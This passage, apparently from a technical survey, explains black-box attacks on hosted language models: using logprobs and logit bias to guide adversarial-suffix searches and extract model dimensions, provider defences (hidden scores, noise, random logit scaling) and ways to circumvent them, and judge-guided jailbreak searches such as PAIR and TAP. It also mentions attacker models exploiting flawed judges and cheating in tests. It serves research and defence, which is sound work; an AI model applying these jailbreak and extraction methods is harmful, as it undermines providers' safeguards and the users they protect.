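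Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) had the same problem with OpenAI's models in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They suggested that OpenAI might be running several copies of a model on different hardware. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so two machines that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different totals. This is plausible, but they could not check it from outside the company.

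They also found a way to work with the variation. If each copy gives slightly different probabilities, the gap between its two most likely tokens can identify it. A bias on other tokens leaves that gap unchanged, so an attacker can sort the answers by copy and combine only those from the same one. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four copies, they estimated that recovering one full set of probabilities this way would take 133,000 requests instead of 25,000. Carlini and colleagues did not appear to have the problem, perhaps because they had access to a more stable version of the service.

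For a suffix search, the variation mainly limits how precisely it is worth measuring each token's score. If the eight tokens contributed equally and independently to the 0.068, each score would vary by about 0.024. A binary search that goes much finer than this uses queries to determine digits that may change with the next request. Near the threshold, one unusual answer can also make the search discard the half of the range that contains the true value.

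### Matching the target's tokenizer

A logit bias applies to a numbered entry in the target model's vocabulary, so the attacker needs the model's tokenizer to find the right number. A word often has different entries with and without a leading space. The tokenizer also determines how many tokens the target string contains, and so how many scores the attacker has to pay for.

OpenAI's interface also accepted lists of token numbers, but Hayase and colleagues retokenized their candidates so that a suffix would still work when sent as text.

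Using a surrogate adds a second tokenizer. When Hayase and colleagues did their work, no large open model used OpenAI's tokenizer, so they had to retokenize each candidate for their surrogate. Both models scored the same text, but a swap that changed one token for the target could change several for the surrogate.

### What the same options reveal about the model

An attacker can also use recovered probabilities to learn how a model is built. This relies on the same interface options as finding an input that makes the model misbehave.

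At each position, a model summarises the text so far in a list of h numbers, where h is its hidden dimension. The final layer multiplies this list by a matrix W to produce one logit for each vocabulary token. The hidden dimension is much smaller than the vocabulary, so the logits can't vary independently of each other. In the LLaMA models, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

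If a model has three tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden dimension of 1, the logits for every prompt are multiples of a single list. One prompt might give (2, 1, 0), and others (4, 2, 0) or (−2, −1, 0). With a hidden dimension of 2, the logits for every prompt are combinations of two lists. An attacker can therefore find the hidden dimension by collecting logits for many prompts and counting how many of the lists are independent. Rounding errors make a direct count unreliable, so the attacker calculates the singular values, which measure how much each independent direction contributes, and looks for a sharp drop.

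Carlini and colleagues did this with OpenAI's permission on five of its models. They found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for $1 or $2 each. They also found the dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions but asked them not to publish the two for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

They then recovered the final layer of ada for $4 and of babbage for $12. The recovered matrix differs from the original by an unknown transformation, because rearranging a model's internal numbers and adjusting its layers to match leaves every output unchanged. They estimated that the same attack would cost $2,000 on one GPT-3.5 model and $8,000 on another, but did not carry it out.

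Finlayson and colleagues discovered the method independently. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from a later version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They thought the true dimension was probably 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted results would raise the count. From this they guessed that the model had about 7 billion parameters. This guess is much weaker than the one about dimension because it assumes the model is proportioned like other known models. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have many more.

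They also showed that an attacker who has collected enough independent lists can fill in a new one from roughly h of its entries. For a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, this would make each new list about 25 times cheaper. It helps with tasks that need the whole distribution, such as reconstructing hidden prompts, but not with a suffix search that needs the score of only one token.

None of this gives the attacker an adversarial suffix. Computing GCG's gradients requires every layer of the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the last layer. They also saw no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer.

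The set of outputs a model can produce is almost unique to it, so Finlayson and colleagues proposed using it as a signature to identify the model behind a service. If that model has public weights, an attacker could download them and mount a stronger attack by computing gradients directly. But a small amount of further training would change the signature.

### Interfaces with no logit bias

In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover a full set of probabilities from an interface without logit bias. In July 2026, Ellis, Wang and colleagues reported in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that such an interface can still reveal a model's approximate size. Their attack, NightVision, needs only the logprob of each token the model outputs and the model's response time.

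To estimate the hidden dimension, NightVision uses prompts that leave the model very unsure what comes next, such as strings that mix several writing systems. It sends each prompt many times, up to a million in the largest tests, and records the logprob of each returned token. It then keeps only the tokens that appeared for every prompt in a chosen group, so that their logprobs form a complete table. The attack estimates the hidden dimension from the number of independent directions in this table, much as Carlini and colleagues did.

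NightVision estimates the number of layers from response times. When the prompt is long and the reply is very short, the model spends most of the response time processing the prompt. Ellis and colleagues modelled this processing time as proportional to the number of layers, the hidden dimension and the square of the prompt's length. They fitted the formula to models whose structure they knew, then solved it for the number of layers in the target model.

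On 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters, the attack's estimate of the hidden dimension was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, the estimates of depth and total parameters were off by about 53% on average, even when the attack started from an accurate hidden dimension. The timing formula also needed different settings for one model family, Qwen 3.5. Commercial services would probably be harder to time, since an outsider doesn't know their hardware or how many other requests they are handling.

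The attack also typically took about 400 billion tokens per target, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $1 per million tokens. To estimate the hidden dimension to within 30%, Ellis and colleagues needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the method by Carlini and colleagues that uses logit bias and only the top token's logprob.

NightVision can use whichever tokens appear, but a suffix search needs the score of a particular token. At the normal temperature, an attacker would have to send an average of one million requests before "Quince" appeared and the interface reported its logprob. That is about a hundredth of the number needed to estimate the probability by counting how often "Quince" appears, but it would still score only one token for one candidate suffix.

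## What commercial interfaces reveal and why they withhold scores

Most hosted models give an attacker no log-probabilities. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to each of the 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of the 710 endpoints that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request.

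### What each provider returned

The table combines this survey with documentation, published experiments and users' reports. A dash means that the evidence for that row covers only logprobs.

| Provider and models | Date | Logprobs per position | Logit bias | Scores for prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 20 | Affects the reply but not the reported list (since March 2024) | No (since 2023) |
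| OpenAI: o-series, GPT-5 | 2025 | None, according to users | – | – |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Early 2026 | Up to 20 with reasoning off, but users' results conflict | – | – |
| Anthropic: all Claude models, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | Late 2026 | None (request ignored) | Ignored | No |
| Google: Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2025 | At least 5 | – | – |
| xAI: all models on OpenRouter | 2025 | 8 | – | – |
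| Microsoft Azure: GPT-4o | 2025 | 5 | – | – |
| Fireworks: open-weight models | 2025 | 5 | – | – |
| Lambda, Nebius, Chutes, Crusoe, Hyperbolic: open-weight models | 2025 | 20 | – | – |

The Google row is based on the attack by Wang, Hu and Wagner, which needed five logprobs per position. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) could still get logprobs from two older GPT models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, but the other closed endpoints it tried either rejected the request or answered without usable scores.

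### Unsupported, ignored or available with reasoning off

An interface that doesn't support logprobs can reject a request for them or silently ignore it. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that ignores such requests. The layer lets developers use OpenAI's software with Claude models, but a caller who asks for logprobs gets a normal reply with an empty logprobs field, and a logit bias has no effect. A tester might wrongly conclude that the bias was too small to change the reply. The layer is separate from Anthropic's main interface, but Andriushchenko and colleagues could not get logprobs from Claude models in 2024 either.

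According to the same page, recent Claude models reject any temperature below 1, so a caller can't force greedy decoding. Carlini and colleagues had warned that free control of temperature could leak logits through repeated queries. The limit makes that harder, whether or not Anthropic intended it to.

OpenAI tends to reject requests for log probabilities (logprobs) from its reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Users of its developer forum quote the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". In the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, one user wrote that no OpenAI reasoning model had offered logprobs since o1-preview, which came out in September 2024.

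The situation is less clear for the models after GPT-5, which let the caller turn reasoning off. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user with reasoning off got server errors from GPT-5.2, although the same request had worked a few days earlier and still worked on GPT-5.1. A second user could not reproduce this. For that user, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the logprob of each output token, but gave an error when asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reported 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 and an error from GPT-5.4 mini. These were generic server errors, unlike the explicit refusals for earlier reasoning models, so a fault seems more likely than a change of policy.

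An attacker who gets scores this way is measuring the model with reasoning off. A suffix that works in that mode might fail once the model reasons before answering.

Reasoning models can return logprobs if the provider allows it. Chauvin and colleagues tracked logprobs from xAI's Grok 4 and from Crusoe's hosted version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

### How OpenAI restricted its interface

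Until around September 2023, attackers could combine OpenAI's echo and logprobs options to score a whole target string in one request. OpenAI then blocked the combination but still allowed each option alone.

OpenAI also added logprobs to Chat Completions, its interface for chat models, on 15 December 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

Before publishing their method for extracting a model's final layer, Carlini and colleagues disclosed it to the affected providers. In March 2024, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the reported list of top tokens, so callers could no longer use it to make an unlisted token appear there. Developers who relied on OpenAI's changelog would have missed the change, because its two entries for that month concern a different product, the Assistants API. Google also changed its interface after the disclosure.

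Carlini and colleagues had proposed a similar restriction, letting callers use logit bias or logprobs but not both in one request. They estimated that their attack was ten times cheaper with both. Finlayson and colleagues thought OpenAI was relying on the remaining cost to protect its models. They estimated that mapping the output space of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $16,000 without logprobs and $512 with them. They pointed out that only one person would have to pay for the mapping, because anyone could reuse a published map to recover later outputs more cheaply.

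A smaller restriction followed on 24 September 2025. Chauvin and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter had started requiring at least 16 output tokens per request, though OpenAI's own interface did not. RAL and PAL asked for one token per scoring query, so such a minimum would multiply their output costs by 16.

### Why providers withhold scores

Model extraction is the best-documented reason for withholding scores. Employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI co-wrote "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", which reports that both companies changed their interfaces in response to its extraction attack. OpenAI has also publicly cited competition and safety as its reasons for keeping GPT-4's architecture secret. That explanation wasn't about logprobs, but an interface that lets outsiders work out a model's dimensions undermines the secrecy.

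Outsiders have inferred the other reasons for withholding scores. One is to hinder distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. Probabilities make this more efficient because they also show which other answers were likely. If a model outputs "rain", the text alone doesn't show that "snow" was a close second. Developers can still distil from text alone, so withholding scores makes copying less efficient but doesn't prevent it.

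Providers may also withhold scores to protect hidden reasoning, such as Claude's, which Anthropic's compatibility layer leaves out of the response. Morris and colleagues showed that probabilities can reveal a hidden prompt. The probabilities of an answer also depend on the reasoning behind it, so a provider could reasonably worry that they would reveal that reasoning too.

Providers may withhold scores for reasoning models because the scores are less informative, rather than to protect secrets. If the hidden reasoning ends with "so the capital is Sydney", the model will probably give "Sydney" a probability close to 1 in its answer, even though the capital of Australia is Canberra. The score would then mostly measure whether the model copied its conclusion correctly.

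The difficulty of producing and sending scores only partly explains why providers withhold them. Finlayson and colleagues suggested that providers withhold full lists because the lists are large and expensive to send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and four bytes per score, a 500-token reply would come with 200 megabytes of scores. But a list of 20 tokens is tiny, and the model has already computed the logits to choose its reply.

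Providers may also want to make jailbreak searches harder. This is plausible, but it is an inference too.

### What users and auditors lose

Developers use logprobs to decide when to trust an answer. This works if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely are right. A developer can then send low-probability answers to a person for checking. One forum user used logprobs this way in a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, but had to drop the check after moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini.

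Logprobs also let outsiders check whether a provider has changed a model without telling its users. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the prompt "x", requested one token of output each time, and averaged the logprob of each token that appeared in the returned lists. They compared the averages from two periods. In tests on five small open models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training.

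| Method | Overall accuracy of detection (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Comparison of sampled replies | 0.67 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They couldn't confirm these changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details of earlier suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

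Withholding scores is hardest to justify for open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights and compute every score, so a host that hides logprobs gives the model little protection. Hiding them also makes it harder for customers to check that they are getting the model they paid for.

Auditors of closed models must use weaker tests. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* measures how much a model's choice of action depends on context that should not support it. The full method places the chosen action in the model's reply and reads its probability. GPT-4o's interface does not allow that, so the researchers asked the model a yes-or-no question about the action and compared the logprobs of "yes" and "no". They excluded five GPT-4o mini results from one version of the test because "yes" or "no" was missing from the logprobs the interface returned.

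Finlayson and colleagues argued that the benefits of exposing full outputs outweigh the harms to providers. An auditor could use these outputs to distinguish a change to a hidden prompt from a complete retraining, or to find out that a company was selling someone else's model against its licence. They played down the harm because knowing a model's hidden dimension does not help a competitor build a better model, and people already knew how to copy models and reconstruct prompts. But they were considering extraction and copying, and did not weigh how scores help someone search for a jailbreak.

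### Shorter lists and coarser numbers

A provider can shorten the list of token probabilities instead of removing it. In the restaurant chatbot example, the first useful replacement raised the probability of "Plums" to 0.0005. If the fifth most likely token has a probability of 0.002 and the twentieth has 0.0004, the attacker sees this improvement with a list of 20 tokens but not with a list of five.

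A shorter list therefore makes it harder to start a search but gives little protection once the target token appears in it. An attacker can also begin with a hand-written prompt that already makes the target fairly likely, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did.

Short lists of logits can leak other information too. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers used the logits of the 20 most likely tokens to predict facts about the input that the user had not asked about. The predictions were better than chance with as few as 100 training examples.

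Rounding logprobs seems to hurt legitimate users more than it hinders attackers. If the chatbot's interface rounded every logprob to a whole number, the four useful replacements would take "Plums" from −9 to −8, −5, −2 and −1, so the attacker would still see each improvement. Real searches often make smaller gains, and coarse rounding would slow those searches down. But for users, a rounded logprob of −1 could mean any probability from 22% to 61%, which makes it almost useless for deciding whether to trust an answer.

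Some defences against extraction would not hinder a suffix search. Carlini and colleagues considered limiting the number of logit-bias queries about any one prompt. Extraction needs many such queries per prompt, but a suffix search needs only one or two before moving to a new prompt. They also showed how to disguise a model's hidden dimension by adding small random components to its final layer. This barely changes the model's probabilities, which the suffix search uses.

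They also proposed replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model may not output. This keeps one of the main legitimate uses of logit bias and blocks their extraction attack. It could still help a suffix search if the interface recalculated its list of top tokens after removing the blocked ones. If the interface reported five tokens and "Plums" ranked eighth, blocking the top three would move "Plums" to fifth, so it would appear in the list.

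### Noise and averaging

Carlini and colleagues noted that enough random noise would stop their attack but could make the model less useful. Noise is also a weak defence against a search, because the attacker can average it out over repeated queries. Suppose a provider adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reported loss, and the true losses of two suffixes differ by 3. A single comparison would pick the wrong suffix about 24% of the time. Averaging eight queries for each suffix would reduce this to about 2%. Many searches could make progress even with the 24% error rate.

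With this defence, the attacker needs eight times as many queries, but an error of one standard deviation would multiply or divide the probabilities that legitimate users see by 20. The audits by Chauvin and colleagues use the same kind of averaging, because logprobs already vary between identical requests. Ten samples from each version of a model were enough for their tests.

### Random Logit Scaling

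Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, propose multiplying all the logits by a random number instead of adding noise. For each query, the defence draws a number m from a fixed range and reports scores based on m × z in place of the logits z. Since m is positive, the order of the classes never changes, and neither does the top answer. The ratio between any two probabilities is raised to the power m:

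p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ)ᵐ

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "rain", "snow" and "fog", the true probability of "rain" is 0.665. If the defence multiplies the logits by a random m, the interface reports 0.51 when m is 0.5 and 0.99995 when m is 10. An attacker who sees the score rise after changing the input can't tell whether the change helped or m was larger.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested the defence on image classifiers, with up to 10,000 queries per image. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 classifier they trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The attack is Square, a random search that changes square patches of the image. Calibration error is the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

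| Defence | Attack success rate | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | – | 0.027 |
| Noise added to the image | 79% | −3.4 | 0.045 |
| Noise added inside the network | 71% | −0.6 | 0.027 |
| Noise added to the logits | 66% | −0.4 | 0.026 |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 60% | 0 | 0.040 |
| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 1,000 | 43% | 0 | 0.045 |

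Random scaling also beat the noise defences in most of the tests with other attacks and classifiers. On ResNet-50, a classifier for larger photographs, the wider range cut the Square attack's success rate from 100% to 49%.

The wider range works largely by removing the information in the scores, so a provider that chose it would return little more than the label. More than 99% of its draws are above 10, which usually pushes the reported confidence close to 1. The calibration error also supports this explanation. ResNet-18 was wrong on 4.47% of the test images, so it would have a calibration error of 0.0447 if it always reported complete confidence. With the wider range, the measured error was 0.0447 to 0.0448.

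Averaging weakens this defence too. When the attacker averaged 100 queries at each step, Square's success rate against the wider range was 73%, compared with 36% in a separate test without averaging. Successful attacks took about 2,000 queries on average, up from 115 for the undefended classifier. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could remove the effect of the randomness by repeating queries enough times.

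A fixed distortion of the scores is risky because attackers can adapt to it. The defence Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) reshapes the scores into a wave so that a search gets stuck in false low points. Reversing the direction of the search whenever it stopped making progress raised the Square attack's success rate against AAA from 46% to 81%, but it also raised the average number of queries per success from 115 to 2,946.

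### Whether the results carry over to text

Dashtbani and colleagues did not test language models, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well random scaling would protect one. Random scaling should still disrupt a simple suffix search. With m between 0.5 and 10, the gap between two tokens' reported scores could vary by a factor of 20 between identical requests, which would hide the effect of most token swaps. The provider would have to scale only the reported scores and choose the model's words from the original logits, because a small m would otherwise make sampled text more random.

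A list of top tokens would also let the attacker work around the scaling. Scaling preserves the order of the tokens, so an attacker could see the target move from fifth place to second without relying on the scores. Classifiers also expose the order of their labels, but when an attack only has to cause a misclassification, the correct label stays in first place until the attack succeeds, so its rank doesn't show progress.

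The attacker could also cancel m by comparing gaps within a single reply. In the weather example, the logprob gap between "rain" and "snow" is m, and the gap between "rain" and "fog" is 2m, so the first is always half the second. For a suffix search, the attacker could divide the gap between the top token and the target by the gap between the top token and a third token. This score would be imperfect, because a new suffix also affects the third token. But it would reach zero exactly when the target became the model's top choice, and it would take one query instead of 100. Dashtbani and colleagues report only one adaptive attack against their own defence, which is averaging, so their results don't show how the defence would hold up against this one.

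## Using moderation scores, judge models and stated confidence instead

When an interface returns only text, the attacker can look for a score elsewhere. The provider may run a separate service that rates text for harmful content, a second language model can grade the replies, or the attacker can ask the target model how close an attempt came. None of these gives the probability of the target string, but a score can still guide a search if it ranks the input that better serves the attacker's goal above the other more often than chance.

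### Moderation scores

A moderation service is a classifier that scores text for categories such as hate speech or sexual content, so that developers can filter user messages and model replies. In 2024, Hayase and colleagues found that the scores returned by one production moderation endpoint were enough to guide a search for text it failed to flag.

If the attacker only wants to get past the classifier, the moderation score measures that goal directly. It is a poor guide to a jailbreak, because the classifier and the chat model are separate systems, and the chat model may refuse a prompt that scores low. Scoring the reply can also mislead the attacker, since a news report that quotes a threat may score high, while a useful answer to a harmful request may use neutral language and score low.

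### Judge models in PAIR and TAP

A judge model grades the target's reply against the attacker's request, which measures the attack's success more directly than a moderation score does. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack that uses a judge this way, called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and the judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, writes a short assessment of what to improve, and tries again. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

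PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences, so filters that catch gibberish suffixes do little against them. One such filter cut PAIR's success rate on Vicuna-13B from 88% to 81%, but cut GCG's from 56% to 3%.

For each request, Chao and colleagues ran 30 conversations with the attacker model and allowed three prompts in each, for at most 90 queries to the target. Across 100 requests, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48% against GPT-4. It did badly against Llama-2-7B (4%), Claude Instant 1.2 (3%) and Claude 2.1 (0%).

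The "twenty queries" in the PAIR paper's title reflects only successful attacks, which took 10 queries on average on Vicuna and 23.7 on GPT-4. Failed attacks used all 90. With the failures included, PAIR sent GPT-4 about 58 queries per request, or about 121 for each jailbreak it found.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker model writes four variants of every prompt still in play. An evaluator model discards the variants that no longer ask for the original information, and the rest go to the target. The evaluator then grades the replies from 1 to 10. If any reply scores 10, the search ends. Otherwise, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round. Ten rounds could take up to 400 queries, but the average was below 30 on most targets.

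The table gives Mehrotra and colleagues' results for both attacks on 50 requests. GPT-4 was the evaluator during the search and also counted the successes. The researchers then recounted them by hand, without knowing which attack had produced each reply.

| Target | TAP, GPT-4's count | TAP, human count | TAP, mean queries | PAIR, GPT-4's count | PAIR, human count | PAIR, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
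| Vicuna-13B | 98% | 84% | 11.8 | 94% | 82% | 14.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 0% | 60.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 80% | 23.1 | 56% | 68% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 28.8 | 60% | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% | 22.5 | 44% | 58% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 16.2 | 78% | 62% | 40.3 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 70% | 16.2 | 86% | 62% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 76% | 12.4 | 81% | 62% | 11.3 |
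| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 116.2 | 24% | 22% | 55.0 |

TAP beats PAIR on every target whether GPT-4 or humans count the successes, but the size of its lead depends on which count is used. On GPT-4 Turbo, it leads by 40 points by GPT-4's count and 18 by the human count. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

### How much the grade contributes

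These attacks seem to use little of the detail in a grade from 1 to 10, even though such a grade looks like a stand-in for a log-probability. When Mehrotra and colleagues had GPT-4 grade replies as pass or fail, TAP succeeded on 86% of requests against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 84% on the ten-point scale.

PAIR gains little from repeated feedback. Chao and colleagues found that a conversation was most likely to produce a jailbreak with its first or second prompt, and that longer conversations brought diminishing returns. Beyond 50 rounds, the attacker model tended to get stuck repeating itself. They also gave the attacker model three kinds of instruction, and the role-playing kind produced 82 of the 88 successful jailbreaks on Vicuna. PAIR's success therefore seems to come more from the attacker model's knowledge of persuasive prompts, and from many independent attempts, than from gradual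 refinement.

TAP's results support the same conclusion. Its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48% when it generated one variant per prompt instead of four, even though the researchers repeated the narrower search 40 times and counted any success. Without the check for off-topic prompts, the rate fell to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. The check uses no queries to the target, but it matters because the attacker model often drifts off topic. Once a prompt was off topic, the next was up to 50% more likely to be off topic too.

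The attacker model also reads the replies, which contain information that a grade leaves out. A flat refusal and an objection to one detail might both get a grade of 2, but the objection shows what to change.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can wrongly pass a failed attack or miss a successful one. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 replies, about half of them jailbreaks. GPT-4 wrongly passed 16% of the failed attacks and missed 7% of the successful ones. Llama Guard, an open model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text, wrongly passed 7% and missed 47%. A rule that looks for refusal phrases wrongly passed 23% and missed 16%. The researchers chose Llama Guard for PAIR because they considered passing a failed attack the worse error, and because anyone can run the same judge.

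Both errors also affect the search itself. A false success stops it before it has found a jailbreak. A missed success makes it discard a working prompt and have the attacker model write another, so Llama Guard's 47% rate of missed successes probably made PAIR waste many queries and lose some jailbreaks.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested this by replacing the evaluator inside TAP while GPT-4 still counted the final successes. The target here is GPT-4 Turbo.

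| Evaluator inside the search | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4% | 4.4 |
| Check for refusal phrases | 4% | 5.6 |
| Llama Guard | 26% | 78.7 |

With GPT-3.5 Turbo or the phrase check, the search usually stopped after about five queries because the evaluator had wrongly reported a success. With Llama Guard it ran much longer, as expected from a judge that misses successes. The comparison is imperfect because the phrase check and Llama Guard couldn't screen out off-topic prompts. But GPT-3.5 Turbo could, and using it still brought the rate down to 4%. An attacker who relied on its verdicts would have believed the attack was working.

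False successes also accumulate with the number of attempts. If a judge counts 2% of failed replies as successes and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁹⁰, or 84%. Real errors aren't independent. PAIR sent Claude 2.1 about 9,000 prompts, and Llama Guard counted none of the replies as successes, although an error rate of 7% would have produced about 630 false ones. Judges probably classify plain refusals well. But searches tend to produce replies that half comply, wander off topic or sound harmful without being useful, and judges probably make most of their mistakes on those.

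Mehrotra and colleagues put GPT-4's false positive rate as a judge at 13% and its false negative rate at 0%. The 0% figure doesn't fit their own results. People counted more PAIR successes than GPT-4 did on both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which could not happen if GPT-4 missed none.

Later audits found larger problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had human labellers rate 6,642 replies from attacks on four open models, all flagged as harmful by an automatic judge. By the paper's counts, the labellers rated only 1,437 of these replies (22%) as harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. On a balanced subset, four other judges did only slightly better than chance. This understates how well judges do in general, because a sample of flagged replies leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. The sample does fairly represent what a search returns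 when it stops at the first flagged reply.

The same paper found that Best-of-N was one of the attacks whose success rates were most inflated by judge errors. Best-of-N makes random changes to a prompt up to 10,000 times and keeps the result the judge scores highest. The paper classes PAIR as an attack that works without judge feedback, which contradicts both its own description of PAIR and that of Chao and colleagues.

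Judges can also disagree so much that a success rate is nearly meaningless. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured judges' precision (the share of flagged replies that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful replies that are flagged). A specialised classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general chat models used as judges had similar or better precision, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. If 50 of 100 replies were harmful, the classifier would give a success rate of about 58%, and the judge with the lowest recall would give less than 4%.

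### Searching for what the judge likes

The longer a search runs against one judge, the more it favors outputs that the judge scores wrongly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a harmless case from a system of self-improving agents, in which a change with no real content matched the judge's phrasing and raised the score. The judge agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories used to tune it, but 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

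By 2026, researchers were training attacker models on this kind of feedback instead of only prompting them, which makes flaws in the judge more likely to be exploited. In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a single automatic detector supplied the reward, and the attacker model learned simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often. Training on varied goals, each with its own grading instructions for a judge model, largely avoided this. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes an attacker model for testing OpenAI's systems, warns that the attacker model can also cheat by editing parts of the test conversation that a real attacker could not reach.

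Text similarity is a cruder score. The attacker compares the reply with the text they want, for example by counting shared words. Suppose the attacker wants the restaurant's chatbot to say "Tonight's dessert is plums". The refusal "I can't say what tonight's dessert is" shares three of those four words, while "Plums, if you must know" shares only one but reveals the secret. Comparing meanings instead of words would help somewhat, but a refusal and an answer about the same subject can still look alike. TAP's phrase check, a related shortcut, looks for signs of refusal instead of signs of success, and it wrongly counted too many other replies as jailbreaks.

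### Asking the target how confident it is

A judge model can assess only the text the target wrote. The target's stated confidence might provide more information, and *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used it to guide a search without a surrogate or a judge.

Asking a model to rate its own confidence gave too coarse a signal to guide an image attack. In an experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model with readable logits, the model was also asked at each step of the attack to rate from 1 to 100 its confidence that the picture showed a dog. The logit changed gradually, but nearly all the ratings were 0, 5 or 95. If the rating is 95 both before and after a useful change, a search that relies on ratings has no basis for keeping the change. The same pattern appeared in closed models.

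Other researchers have found similar behaviour in ordinary question answering. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025), GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of all examples across 12 datasets. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small open models stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not the answer was right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that models' average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities, and even further above their accuracy.

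Zhang and colleagues found that a model's comparisons between inputs can replace log-probabilities in a random search. They showed the model the current input and a slightly changed one, and asked which was closer to the goal.

The researchers could check Qwen2.5-VL-72B's choices against its logits. The model sometimes chose the worse image, but only when the two logits were close, so these mistakes set the search back only slightly. More often it failed to identify an improvement, which slows the search but doesn't reverse its progress. If the model identified one improvement in three, for example, the search would need about three times as many queries to make the same progress.

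Comparing confidence scores works even if the model is badly calibrated. A model that reports 95% when it is right 60% of the time, and 97% when it is right 65% of the time, is far too confident but still ranks the two cases correctly. A model that always reports 50% and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless to a search because they never change. Shrivastava and colleagues make the same point about measures of calibration. They also had models choose which of two questions they were more likely to have answered correctly, then combined many such choices into a ranking. Across five models and 14 sets of questions, this beat direct ratings by only 3.5% on average on a measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. However, they paired unrelated questions, while an attacker compares two versions of the same input.

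### Results with and without log-probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested comparisons on 57 images that every target had classified correctly, 56 prompt injection cases and 50 harmful requests. The image attacks were limited to 1,000 queries and the jailbreaks to 200. The table shows some of the attack success rates, and a dash means the interface didn't return log-probabilities.

| Attack | Target | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search with comparisons |
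|---|---|---|---|---|
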